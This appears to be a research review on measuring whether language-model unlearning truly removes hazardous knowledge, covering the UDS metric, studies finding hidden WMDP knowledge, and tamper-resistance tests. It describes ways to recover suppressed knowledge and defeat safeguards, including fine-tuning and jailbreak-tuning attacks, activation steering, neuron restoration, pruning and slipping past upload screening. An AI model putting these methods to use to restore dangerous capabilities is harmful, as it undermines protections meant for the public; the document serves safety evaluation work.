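Lee, Kim and Jo designed the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS) for language models. It tests whether the original model can still get the answer from the unlearned model's activations. For one forget-set question whose answer contains the phrase "historical fiction", the calculation goes as follows:

1. The tester gives the original model the question and the true answer, and notes the log-probability of each token in the phrase.
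2. The tester runs the original model again, but at one layer replaces its activations with the retrained model's, at the positions where the model predicts the phrase. The average fall in log-probability is D_ret for that layer. The tester repeats this for every layer.
3. The tester drops every layer where D_ret is 0.05 or less.
4. For the remaining layers, the tester repeats the replacement with the unlearned model's activations, which gives D_unl. Values below zero count as zero and values above D_ret count as D_ret.
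5. The score for the question is the sum of D_unl over those layers, divided by the sum of D_ret.

A score of 1 means that the unlearned model's activations help the original model no more than the retrained model's do, and 0 means that the knowledge is intact. The overall score is the average over all questions.

The "historical fiction" example comes from a model trained to prefer answers like "I don't know". At layer 13, the retrained model's activations reduced the log-probability by 1.299, which leaves each token with about 27 per cent of its former probability on average. The unlearned model's activations reduced it by 0.299, which leaves about 74 per cent. The ratio for that layer is 0.23, and the UDS for the whole question is 0.209. Lee, Kim and Jo also calculated a logit-lens score of 0.801 on the same scale. That score indicated complete erasure at layers where the UDS indicated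 that the phrase was largely intact.

They attribute the gap to the lens's fixed matrix, which can't read distorted activations that the original model's remaining layers can still process. The second step of the calculation guards against the possibility that those layers already contain the answer and need only the author's name to produce it. The retrained model's activations also carry the name, so if the name were enough, they would not harm the answer and the tester would drop the layer. In this example, the tester dropped the earliest layers for this reason.

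A low UDS is therefore good evidence that the unlearned model's activations contain something specific to the forget set that the original model can turn into the answer, but it doesn't show that the unlearned model's own later layers can do the same.

A high score is weaker evidence of removal. The score can't rise above 1, so a model with ruined activations scores the same as a perfectly unlearned one, and Lee, Kim and Jo advise checking general ability as well. Noise could also raise the score without removing any knowledge. RMU, which uses a random vector, scored 0.667 in its best configuration, slightly above NPO's 0.619. Some of RMU's score may reflect noise that stops the original model from reading the activations, rather than erased knowledge.

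The ends of the UDS scale follow from its definition. Lee, Kim and Jo checked the values in between with models that had trained on only part of the forget set. Models trained without 10 per cent of the set scored between 0.10 and 0.15, and models trained without half of it scored between 0.46 and 0.50. In their own comparison, the UDS ranked first among 20 metrics. However, they tested it only on TOFU, whose facts are short phrases that models learned through fine-tuning. They leave open how it would work on longer answers or on knowledge from pretraining.

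Scores for individual questions can show differences between question types that an average hides. One model trained to reply "I don't know" scored 0.624 on yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 on names, book titles and other details. Lee, Kim and Jo suggest that "I don't know" partly contradicts an answer of "yes", so training changes deeper layers, whereas "I don't know" has no connection with a book title. Only 21 of the 361 questions were yes-or-no questions, so the 0.624 figure is uncertain.

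### How 23 unlearned models hid their answers

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's Fellows programme, is the largest study of the internals of models with hazardous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined 23 public models that developers had put through unlearning with WMDP's cybersecurity material, and concluded that most of the unlearning methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

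In their study, the full text of the right answer still ranked first in 14 of the 23 models on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. An outsider could repeat this test without looking inside a model, through any API that returns the probability of a chosen text.

The figure has no baseline from a model without the knowledge, and the 25 per cent expected from guessing would be too low. Some right answers are worded more plausibly than the wrong ones, so a model that knew nothing about hacking might still rank them first. The original model probably got many of these questions right, so they are over-represented among the questions that Shone and Dunlap counted.

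Evidence from inside the models is harder to dismiss. Shone and Dunlap studied individual neurons, each of which adds a fixed vector to the activations, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires. Unlearning can therefore disrupt an answer by making a few neurons fire much harder, without changing whatever stores the answer.

According to Infobae, the methods that scored best on the standard multiple-choice test made certain neurons fire 20 to 100 times more strongly on cybersecurity text but hardly at all on other text. The extra signal acts as noise that disrupts the calculation of the answer. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular kind of input triggers.

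Models trained with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO or TAR, a method meant to resist tampering, seemed to compute the answer in the middle layers and suppress it near the end. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press account, reports that neurons already active on all kinds of text fired 3 to 50 times more strongly, and hundreds of times more strongly under TAR. The damage therefore also spread to unrelated text.

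Hong and colleagues (2024) had found something similar by restoring parts of unlearned models. According to Lee, Kim and Jo's summary, unlearning by fine-tuning changed how strongly neurons in the last layers fired but not the vectors those neurons add, which left the stored knowledge intact.

### Undoing the disruption

Shone and Dunlap tested their explanation by returning selected neurons to their state before unlearning. In several models, restoring a few dozen neurons was enough to put some of the suppressed answers back in first place, 新智元 reports. One of the models has about 460,000 neurons. Restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect.

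This experiment may be flawed because the restored neurons come from the original model and might bring back some of the deleted knowledge. A few dozen neurons are unlikely to hold much of what a model knows about cybersecurity, but the experiment can't rule it out.

A second intervention largely avoids the problem. On cybersecurity questions, unlearning had shifted the activations in one common direction. If u is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the tester can remove it from the activations h by computing

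h − (h·u)u.

This only removes a direction, the same one for every question, so it can't supply a different right answer to each. For two methods, CUT and K-FADE (unrelated to the FADE metric), it raised the share of questions with the right answer ranked first from 32–47 per cent to 72–84 per cent. The recovered answers must have come mostly from the unlearned models themselves.

The same reasoning explains why researchers suspect that RMU is shallow. Pushing activations towards a fixed random vector doesn't require the model to erase anything. If RMU mostly adds the vector to the usual activations, a tester can find it by comparing activations on hazardous and harmless text, and then subtract it. Arditi and Chughtai developed a test like this that removes a direction associated with the forget set. Such a test can fail to recover knowledge the model still has, for instance if the disruption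 spans several directions.

Removing a direction from a model's activations doesn't help if the tester has looked for the wrong one. *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* tested whether unlearned models still have biology knowledge behind ordinary refusals. It covered six unlearning methods, including RMU and NPO, and searched each model's activations for a direction that controlled refusal. It found a clean one in only one model, trained with a variant of RMU. Removing that direction reduced the refusal rate from 98 per cent to zero, but that alone doesn't show that the knowledge came back, because a model that has stopped refusing may still give wrong answers.

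Shone and Dunlap's results also don't show what happened in the other nine models. A low rank for the right answer could mean that the knowledge is gone or that the disruption affects the answer text too. Inc. Russia notes that the study doesn't prove that complete removal is impossible, since it covers only particular models and methods. Shone and Dunlap also didn't test whether any of the 23 models could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

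### What a tester needs

These measurements require different materials.

| Measurement | Access to the unlearned model | Other models needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of answer texts | Probabilities of chosen texts | The original, to select questions it got right |
| Linear probe | Activations | A retrained model, as a control |
| Logit lens | Activations and the final matrix | A retrained model, as a control |
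| IDI | Activations and the network's layers | The original and a retrained model |
| UDS | Activations | The original and a retrained model |
| Restoring neurons | Weights that the tester can change | The original |

Method developers usually have everything in the table and can use the results to choose settings. When Lee, Kim and Jo added the UDS to the score they used for this, the best NPO configuration changed to one with a higher learning rate and a UDS about 0.2 higher. Developers who only want to compare methods don't need a retrained model. Using only the unlearned models' activations, the UDS ranked 150 models in almost the same order as it did with a retrained model (a rank correlation of 0.994), but without the retrained model, no fixed point on the scale means "erased".

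An outside auditor who receives only the unlearned weights can run a probe with random-label controls or apply the logit lens. To properly test a developer's claim of removal, the auditor should also ask for the original model, the forget set and, if one exists, a retrained model.

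## Which tests matter when the weights are released?

A developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer filter its replies, count queries, or recall downloaded copies. With enough training, anyone who has the files can teach a capable model almost anything. The effort needed to make the model answer a dangerous question therefore matters more than whether it answers when released.

Once the weights are released, only one person has to restore the unlearned knowledge, because that person can upload the altered weights for everyone else to download. The developer should therefore test against the most capable attacker who is likely to try, even if most users never would.

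### Relearning curves

To measure the cost, a tester fine-tunes the unlearned model and tests it at intervals. The *relearning curve* plots the score on the forgotten material, S(b), against the budget spent so far, b, in training steps, tokens of data or computation. Two figures summarise it:

- the score at a fixed budget B, which is S(B);
- the budget needed to reach a chosen score τ, which is the smallest b for which S(b) ≥ τ.

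Suppose two unlearned models both score 27 per cent on WMDP's biology questions. After 100 steps of fine-tuning, model A scores 30 per cent and model B scores 40. After 1,000 steps, A scores 55 and B scores 45. A test that stops at 100 steps favours A, and one that stops at 1,000 favours B. If the developer instead counts the steps each model takes to reach a chosen score, the ranking depends just as much on that score. A takes longer to reach 35 per cent, but B takes longer to reach 50.

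In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) test models every 100 steps during a 500-step attack. They found that scores don't always move in one direction and that models sometimes recover temporarily. An attacker can save the model at its most useful point, so the tester should record the best score reached within the budget, not just the last one.

Their summary figure, the tamper resistance integral, is harder to interpret because it combines safety and capability. At each checkpoint, they multiply safety (the share of WMDP biology questions the model gets wrong) by capability (its average accuracy on three general tests), then take the area under the resulting curve. An ordinary model with a safety of 0.4 and a capability of 0.8 would get 0.32 at a checkpoint, nearly the same as the 0.315 for a well-defended but weaker model with 0.7 and 0.45. In the published ranking, an undefended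 Llama 3.1 model scores 0.316, above a Llama 3 model defended with representation rerouting, at 0.297. A developer deciding whether to release a model therefore needs the safety and capability curves separately.

Papers that report a test's budget only in steps are hard to compare, because the amount of text per step can vary. The 500 steps in *TamperTest* cover at most about 8 million tokens, at eight passages of up to 2,048 tokens per step. A test with larger batches could use many times more text in the same number of steps.

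### Related and harmless training data

An attacker who holds part of the forget set can fine-tune on it, but less revealing text can also work. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to make a small model forget ten TOFU authors, then fine-tuned it on question-and-answer pairs that never mentioned the book title they wanted to recover. In one case, training on pairs about "Promise by the Seine" led the model to name the same author's other book, "Le Petit Sultan". The attack recovered the missing words more than 70 per cent of the time after light unlearning, but less often after heavier unlearning. Its success rate also declined when relearning continued beyond about 40 steps.

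For WMDP, Hu and colleagues assumed that the attacker had none of the forget set. They picked 15 questions, found public articles on the same subjects, and had a GPT model use the articles to write paragraphs of general background. They checked that no paragraph answered a test question. A judge model then scored answers to 70 questions, which were asked without their multiple-choice options. The original Zephyr model averaged 5.92. NPO reduced the average to 1, and relearning raised it to 5.08. Gradient ascent reduced it to 1.67, and relearning raised it to 5.2.

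Part of that rise may come from restored fluency. The unlearned model's replies were close to gibberish, and almost any fine-tuning on clean prose would make them read better to a judge. A second fine-tuning run on unrelated prose would show how much of the rise comes from fluency.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can undo some safeguards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles not focused on biology. The models they had protected with circuit breaking, which scrambles the activations when the forbidden subject comes up, quickly regained their scores on hazardous biology. Someone who adapts a released model for customer service could therefore accidentally remove its unlearning.

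A developer should run all three kinds of test, because each simulates a different person fine-tuning the model. Fine-tuning on the forget set simulates an attacker who has that data, fine-tuning on related public text simulates an attacker who uses what they can find online, and fine-tuning on harmless text simulates an ordinary user. In the first test, the training text must not contain the answers to the test questions. Even then, the tester has to work out whether the model regained old knowledge or learned it anew.

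### Changes that need no training

Many people who download a model *quantise* it, which means rounding the weights to fewer digits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. With four bits per weight, each weight can take only 16 values. Suppose those values are 0.1 apart, and unlearning moved a weight from 0.431 to 0.438. Both numbers round to 0.4, so quantising the unlearned model gives the same weight as quantising the original. Unlearning methods are designed to change the weights as little as possible, to protect the model's other abilities, and rounding can erase such small changes.

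The test takes little compute. The tester quantises the unlearned model to each commonly used precision and repeats the forget-set and retain-set tests. Rounding can damage any model, so the tester should also quantise the original and retrained models and compare all three at each precision.

*Pruning* sets chosen weights or neurons to zero. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which pruning some neurons removed a model's trained refusals. Pruning could also threaten unlearning that relies on a few very active neurons. Shone and Dunlap restored such neurons from the original model. An attacker without the original might get some of the same benefit by switching them off, though that could also damage the model's answers.

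Attackers can also change a model's activations while it runs, without changing the weights. O'Brien and colleagues searched for changes at five layers that would make a model answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied the same changes to new questions. This worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions, even against models whose training data contained little hazardous biology, but it failed when the models had to answer without options. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack gave the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests, so a tester should use both formats before concluding that hazardous knowledge has returned.

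*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance, because someone who runs a model at home can also manipulate prompts and activations with much less effort. A relearning curve should therefore start from the best score these easier attacks achieve, rather than from the model's score without any attack.

### How new seeds overturned a durability claim

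TAR trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks so that real ones will take longer to succeed. Tamirisa and colleagues report in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that a TAR model answered 28.1 per cent of hazardous questions correctly before attack and 35.2 per cent on average afterwards. According to Qi and colleagues, Tamirisa's team claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps after testing 28 attacks, most of which were fine-tuning with different settings.

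An average across attacks is the wrong figure for a released model, because an attacker will use whichever attack works best. If 27 attacks left a model at 34.3 per cent and one brought it to 60, the average would still be 35.2.

Qi and colleagues reran published tests of two defences to see how far the results depended on details. One of the defences, RepNoise, pushes a model's activations on harmful questions towards random noise. Its designers had reported that the model still refused over 90 per cent of the test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, which they presented in a fixed order. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples, ran the attack five times with different random seeds and left everything else unchanged. At two of the learning rates, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended model subjected to the same kind of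 attack. The original result was genuine, since it lay within the range of the five runs, but it came from a single run.

TAR had the same problem. Qi and colleagues ran three of the TAR designers' attack settings on the public model, using the designers' code and five random seeds per attack. Changing the seed alone was enough to make the defence fail. They also designed two new attacks with different learning-rate schedules from the originals. One trained on TAR's retain set, the harmless biology, instead of its forget set. Across the two defences, small changes to the settings, the fine-tuning software or the wording of the test prompts could change the results drastically.

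An attacker can easily run an attack a few more times. If it succeeds with one seed in three, five runs with different seeds have an 87 per cent chance of at least one success. A developer who tests only one seed has a two-in-three chance of reporting that the defence held. The tester should therefore report the worst result over several seeds and settings, and how many they tried.

Durability claims have to specify the attack as well as the budget. Qi and colleagues compare this to the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A claim that a model resists 5,000 steps needs similar conditions on the attack. One published abstract of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* claims only that the safeguards last for hundreds of steps.

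### TamperBench's search for the worst case

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) makes the search for good attack settings part of the test. It cites a review which found that designers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best withstand only several hundred.

TamperBench measures whether a model keeps refusing harmful requests, not whether it has unlearned anything, but its method can also be used to test unlearning. Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters in nine ways. Six attacks fine-tuned the model on harmful data, two fine-tuned it on harmless data, and one perturbed its internal representations while it ran. For each attack on each model, a program tried 40 combinations of settings. An automatic grader scored the replies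 from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly they complied with harmful requests.

The program then chose the most harmful result among those where the model had lost no more than 10 per cent of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, a search can pick models that comply with every request but are too damaged to give useful answers. When Hossain and colleagues removed it, one model's MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from 59 to 18 per cent. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes the same condition in its definition of a successful attack, which requires the attacked model to exceed one threshold on the forbidden subject and another on ordinary tasks.

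For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74. The six attacks with harmful data averaged between 0.76 and 0.84, and the strongest was usually a form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines fine-tuning with jailbreak-style prompts. The maximum is probably a little high because choosing the best of 40 trials favors lucky grading, but that can't explain scores this far from zero.

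Five of the models had built-in defences, most of which made little difference. TAR did best, reducing the worst-case score by 0.12, but its MMLU-Pro accuracy before any attack was about 18 per cent, compared with about 45 for the undefended model. Worse instruction-following accounted for eight points of the gap, and wrong answers for the rest. *TamperTest* also reports low capability for its TAR model, with an average of 0.144. The model's average safety was 0.917, which means that it answered about 8 per cent of the hazardous questions correctly. A score so far below guessing suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers.

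Hossain and colleagues also show that whether a defence looks successful can depend on the attack budget. They tuned the defence Booster against a weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2 per cent harmful data. On one model, Booster reduced the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07, so a paper that reported only this attack could accurately call Booster a success. Against the full-strength attack, the harmfulness score was still at least 0.82 for every setting of the defences they tuned.

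### Keeping the knowledge out from the start

The strongest results come from models that never learned most of the material. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered data. For the others, they used a keyword list to flag documents that might contain hazardous biology. The strong filter removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the main training set. The weak filter differed only in the final stage of training, where it used a classifier to check the flagged documents and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the training computation and did not appear to reduce unrelated abilities.

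O'Brien and colleagues compared the filtered models with copies of the unfiltered model to which they had applied circuit breaking, sometimes with adversarial training on perturbed activations. Before any tampering, the two approaches performed about equally well, with circuit breaking slightly better on multiple-choice questions and filtering slightly better when the model had to answer without options. A developer who ran only ordinary tests would have had no strong reason to pay to train a new model on filtered data.

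O'Brien and colleagues attacked each model by fine-tuning it on 24,453 documents from WMDP's biology forget set for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as the models with circuit breaking, and also kept their low scores during fine-tuning on WikiText. The comparison didn't include RMU, NPO, or TAR (which O'Brien and colleagues considered too expensive and delicate), so the result is evidence only about filtering and circuit breaking.

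Running ten thousand steps still takes little compute. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the whole attack needs roughly 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about nine hours on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, at 40 per cent of its peak speed. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They expect good data to be harder to get than compute, since making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. Good data would be much easier to get for a subject where the dangerous text is already online.

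Filtering also can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models did well on questions about hazardous biology. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt with the passage. An attacker can combine methods that need few resources, so a release test should combine them too.

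Filtering normally requires a separate training run for each version of a model, for example one with virology for trusted laboratories and one without. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called GRAM that avoids this. GRAM adds a small module to the network for each sensitive subject and trains it mainly on text about that subject. Deleting a module before release removes most of what the model learned about its subject. Developers can't apply GRAM to a model that has already been trained.

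Roland and colleagues express the result as a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 means the model predicts text on a subject as well as an ordinary model did after 60 per cent of its training. In an experiment with children's stories, the ratio for one removed topic was 0.61, compared with 0.65 for a model trained on filtered data. Neither ratio is near zero, because any model that can write stories can partly predict a story on a new topic.

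After fine-tuning on the removed subjects, GRAM models recovered about as much as filtered models and substantially less than models with ordinary unlearning. The attacker's budget was about 0.5 million tokens, roughly 1/600 of the budget in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues describe this as a limited adversary and expect partial recovery with more data, even in filtered models. AE Studio (2026), the company behind the research, says in its press release that the removal held against simulated attackers, but it omits the budget. A developer can't decide on a release from that statement, because it doesn't show whether the model would resist for an hour or a month.

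### What newer unlearning methods have changed

Most developers already have a trained model, so they need unlearning that lasts. In 2024, Łucki and colleagues, as well as Deeb and Roger, published evidence that fine-tuning on a few examples could quickly restore unlearned capabilities. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which tries to explain why relearning is so fast, reports that Deeb and Roger recovered over 88 per cent of the forgotten knowledge.

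Xiao and colleagues looked at how a model's activations differ from one forget-set text to another. The activations vary a great deal along a few directions and only slightly along many others. Unlearning mostly changed the high-variance directions, and relearning reversed those changes fastest, often by more than 90 per cent. Their approximate formula for the share of the change that an attack reverses in one direction is

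recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c × variance × steps),

where c is a constant. If ten steps reverse 90 per cent of the change in one direction, they reverse only about 2.3 per cent in a direction with a hundredth of the variance. The attacker would need 1,000 steps to reach 90 per cent there.

Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), therefore excludes the high-variance directions when calculating the unlearning loss. It works best when added to an earlier method, CIR, which removes similar directions from each weight update. The table shows results for WMDP's cybersecurity questions. "MLP breaking" is a basic unlearning method that changes the outputs of the model's middle layers. The attacker fine-tuned on 80 per cent of the forget set, and Xiao and colleagues tested recovery on the other 20 per cent.

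| Accuracy, per cent | General knowledge | Cybersecurity, before relearning | Cybersecurity, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 57.6 | not applicable |
| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| MLP breaking | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

Relearning almost completely undid RMU and plain MLP breaking, as the 2024 results suggest. The combined method kept accuracy after relearning within seven points of guessing and preserved nearly all of the model's general knowledge, which TAR failed to do. MCU helped much less without CIR. Adding it to RMU reduced accuracy after relearning only from 54.6 to 53.9 per cent.

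These results come from the method's designers, as did the first results for TAR and RepNoise. The formula assumes an attacker who runs ordinary fine-tuning on data like the forget set. Someone who knows how MCU works might train on different data or deliberately target the low-variance directions. Until other researchers have tried such attacks, the table is good evidence that the method makes the standard attack harder, but only weak evidence of how hard the easiest attack would be.

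### Should API developers run these tests?

Tampering tests may be useful even to a developer who never releases the weights. Che and colleagues argued in 2025 that these tests can help predict how well untried prompts will work. A search for prompts can only show that the worst possible prompt is at least as bad as the worst one found. Changing the weights or activations gives the tester far more control over the model than choosing its input does, so if even determined tampering can't extract an answer, a prompt probably can't either. The tampering result therefore serves as a cautious estimate of the worst case for prompts.

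The estimate is an observed pattern, not a mathematical limit, and it fails in one case in *Deep Ignorance*. The paper's filtered models resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning but answered questions when the prompt included the right passage. Tampering tests that leave out such passages don't measure what a model can do with information users supply.

For many closed models, the more likely error is to overstate the risk. If prompts recover a forgotten fact in 2 per cent of attempts and fine-tuning recovers it in 60 per cent, the second figure measures an attack that no customer can carry out. A developer who acts on it might damage the model with heavier unlearning or withhold a safe service. The developer might also choose the wrong method. Filtering held up much better than circuit breaking against fine-tuning, but circuit breaking held up better when O'Brien and colleagues put 16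 worked examples in the prompt. Filtering did better on average against an automatic search for a prefix that would unlock many answers at once.

If a model resists tampering, an API developer can be somewhat more confident that it has no hidden weakness to ordinary prompts, though the developer should separately test prompts that contain source material. Successful tampering, like a successful probe, is only a reason to search harder for a prompt that recovers the unlearned knowledge.

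### Fine-tuning services

A company that sells fine-tuning but keeps the weights faces an attacker whose access falls between these two cases. The company can screen uploads and cap the training, and it can also alter the customer's copy after fine-tuning, before anyone queries it.

McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, make use of this. Their method, K-FADE, changes the weights θ to

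θ + ηG⁻¹g.

Here g is the direction in which changing the weights makes the forget-set text less likely, η is the size of the step, and G measures how much a change in the weights disturbs the model's output on the retain set. Suppose a model has two weights, with g = (5, 1), and changing the first weight disturbs the output on the retain set 100 times as much as changing the second. Gradient ascent would change the first weight five times as much as the second. K-FADE divides the two entries of g by 100 and 1, which gives (0.05, 1), so it changes the first weight a twentieth as much as the second. For a real model, G is far too large to compute exactly, so McKinney and colleagues approximate it.

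The company computes this update once and saves it. After a customer fine-tunes the model, which may undo the unlearning, the company applies the saved update again to the customer's copy, which takes almost no computation. McKinney and colleagues found that the saved update often still worked on the fine-tuned model, and that it worked better than reapplied updates from other methods. They don't guarantee that it always will. The further fine-tuning moves the weights, the less reason there is to expect the saved update to work.

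A test of such a service should therefore follow the whole sequence. The tester uploads the most damaging data that gets through the screening, trains up to the limit, lets the company reapply the update, and then runs the prompt tests on the finished copy. Hossain and colleagues point out that attackers can get past screening by hiding harmful training in examples that look acceptable. The tester should also check that the copy still does the customer's task, because the service would be useless if the update removed the customer's own training along with the relearned knowledge. If customers can fine-tune the same copy repeatedly, the test has to include several rounds. If they can download the copy, they can restore the removed knowledge after the company's last update, so the developer should use the tests for released weights.

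## Does a recovery test find old knowledge or teach it anew?

Suppose a tester fine-tunes a model that has unlearned the author Jaime Vasquez, and the model then names Santiago as his birthplace. The model may have still had the birthplace in its weights, or it may have learned it from the tester's data. If one of the training examples mentioned Santiago, the tester can't tell from the result what the model knew before. The data can also help indirectly. If the examples show that most authors in the set were born in capital cities, a model that knows only that Vasquez is Chilean can guess Santiago.

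Some recoveries are too large for new learning to explain. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, cite an attack by Łucki and colleagues on a model unlearned with RMU. Fine-tuning on just five examples from the retain set raised the model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 29.9 to 62.4 per cent, close to the original model's 64.4. Five harmless examples can't contain the answers to the 400 or so additional questions it got right, so the model must still have had most of that knowledge. But many attacks use much more data, or a long automatic search for the right prompt, and Feng and colleagues show that such attacks can also raise the scores of models with nothing to recover.

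### What prompts and training data can add

Łucki's team also searched for a string of 100 tokens that would unlock the RMU model's answers when it came before a question. The best string raised accuracy on the biology questions to nearly 55 per cent. Feng and colleagues calculate whether the string could have held the answers itself. Each token is one of about 32,000, which amounts to log₂ 32,000 ≈ 15 bits, so the whole string can carry about 1,500 bits. Writing down the answer to a four-option question takes 2 bits, so an answer key for 55 per cent of 1,300 questions needs

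1,300 × 0.55 × 2 = 1,430 bits.

The string is therefore long enough to hold the answer key, but its length doesn't show that it did. Łucki's team tuned the string on fewer than ten questions, so the search used almost no information about the other answers.

A second experiment is harder to dismiss. Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the biology test until it had overfitted to the questions, then used seven of them to search for a string that worked well on the overfitted model. Putting this string before the questions raised the ordinary Llama model's accuracy from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent. They conclude that a prompt can inject knowledge. The string may instead have made the model better at multiple-choice tests in general, and testing a string tuned on a model without the extra training would help to distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a model that had never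 undergone unlearning gained 14 points, so a similar gain in an unlearned model is not enough to show that unlearning failed.

Fine-tuning can have the same effect. Feng and colleagues wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each of TOFU's 200 invented authors. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU, on 100, 200 or 500 of them and tested it on others. Since the authors are invented and unrelated, learning about some shouldn't help with the rest, yet accuracy on the other questions rose significantly. The questions must share patterns that give away answers, or the model must have become better at the format. A tester who saw the same rise in an unlearned model could easily have mistaken it for relearning.

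Relearning tended to need fewer examples when the attack data had the same format as the unlearning data, such as multiple-choice questions for both. An outside tester who doesn't know how the developer unlearned the model may therefore pick the wrong format and underestimate how much knowledge remains.

Feng and colleagues also object to drawing conclusions from a single kind of task. With an optimised string like the one Łucki's team used, accuracy was 53.9 per cent when they scored the most likely letter but 26.3 per cent when the model had to write its answer. In another test, they looked for the shortest added text that made a model give the right answer. RMU and NPO both looked slightly better than no unlearning when the model only had to choose among four letters. When it had to write out the answer, RMU still reduced the success rate on biology and cybersecurity, but NPO tended to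 increase it.

They propose two principles. *Minimal information injection* means that a test should add as little information as possible to the model, and *downstream task awareness* means that it should cover the ways people will actually use the model. They also recommend that researchers publish an "injection budget" for each attack and a table of leaks by question format.

Counting bits is a poor way to set that budget, as Feng and colleagues partly concede when they call their measures heuristic. A few pages of harmless biology contain thousands of bits, almost none of which help with the test. The tester needs to know how much information the attack data contain about the particular answers.

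### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test in which the attack data shouldn't reveal the answers at all:

1. The tester collects facts that the model knows and that are independent, so that knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the others.
2. The tester splits them at random into two parts, T and V.
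3. The developer makes the model unlearn both parts.
4. The tester fine-tunes the unlearned model on T and measures its accuracy on V.

If unlearning only taught the model to withhold this kind of fact, fine-tuning on T should reverse that and bring back the facts in V too. If unlearning removed the facts in V, fine-tuning on T can't restore them.

The test rests on a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. (It was 1948.) Unlearning has removed the answer only if the final weights would have been no different, apart from the randomness of training, had the true answer been 1949. In symbols,

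I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where θ is the original weights, U is the unlearning method, Y is the answer and I is mutual information. A model that has learned always to give the wrong one of the two years fails this definition, because anyone who notices the trick can work out the right one.

Deeb and Roger ran the test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient ascent with retain training, and training on incorrect answers. They used 628 questions for T and 157 for V, and considered mainly models that had lost no more than 5 per cent of their accuracy on retained material. Their recovery rate is

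accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining.

| Dataset | Facts | Where the model learned them | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Events of the twentieth century and their dates | Pretraining | Above 88 per cent |
| MMLU | Exam questions, with different subjects in T and V | Pretraining | Above 88 per cent |
| WMDP-Deduped | 785 hazard questions, after strict removal of overlaps | Pretraining | Above 88 per cent |
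| Random Birthdays | Invented names with random birth years | Fine-tuning | High for RMU, below 35 per cent for the other two |

The recovery rate is hard to interpret because it doesn't subtract a baseline, the score of a model not previously trained on the facts. To check that the birthdays were independent, Deeb and Roger also retrained such a model, and its best score on V was 31.2 per cent. If the original model answers nearly every birthday question correctly, this baseline alone gives a recovery rate of about 31 per cent. A rate below 35 per cent may therefore mean that almost nothing came back. Subtracting the baseline matters less when the recovery rate is high. If the original model scores 70 per cent and the baseline is 30, a recovery rate of 88 per cent means a score of about 62, so about 79 per cent of the 40-point difference has returned.

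The birthday result also shows how easily a flaw in the data can change the conclusion. An early version of the dataset accidentally gave some names more than one birthday, and on that version retraining recovered the facts after every unlearning method. After a reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to find and remove the duplicates, most of the information no longer came back after two of the three methods. Roger's post, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, still gives the earlier conclusion that no method came close to halving accuracy on any dataset.

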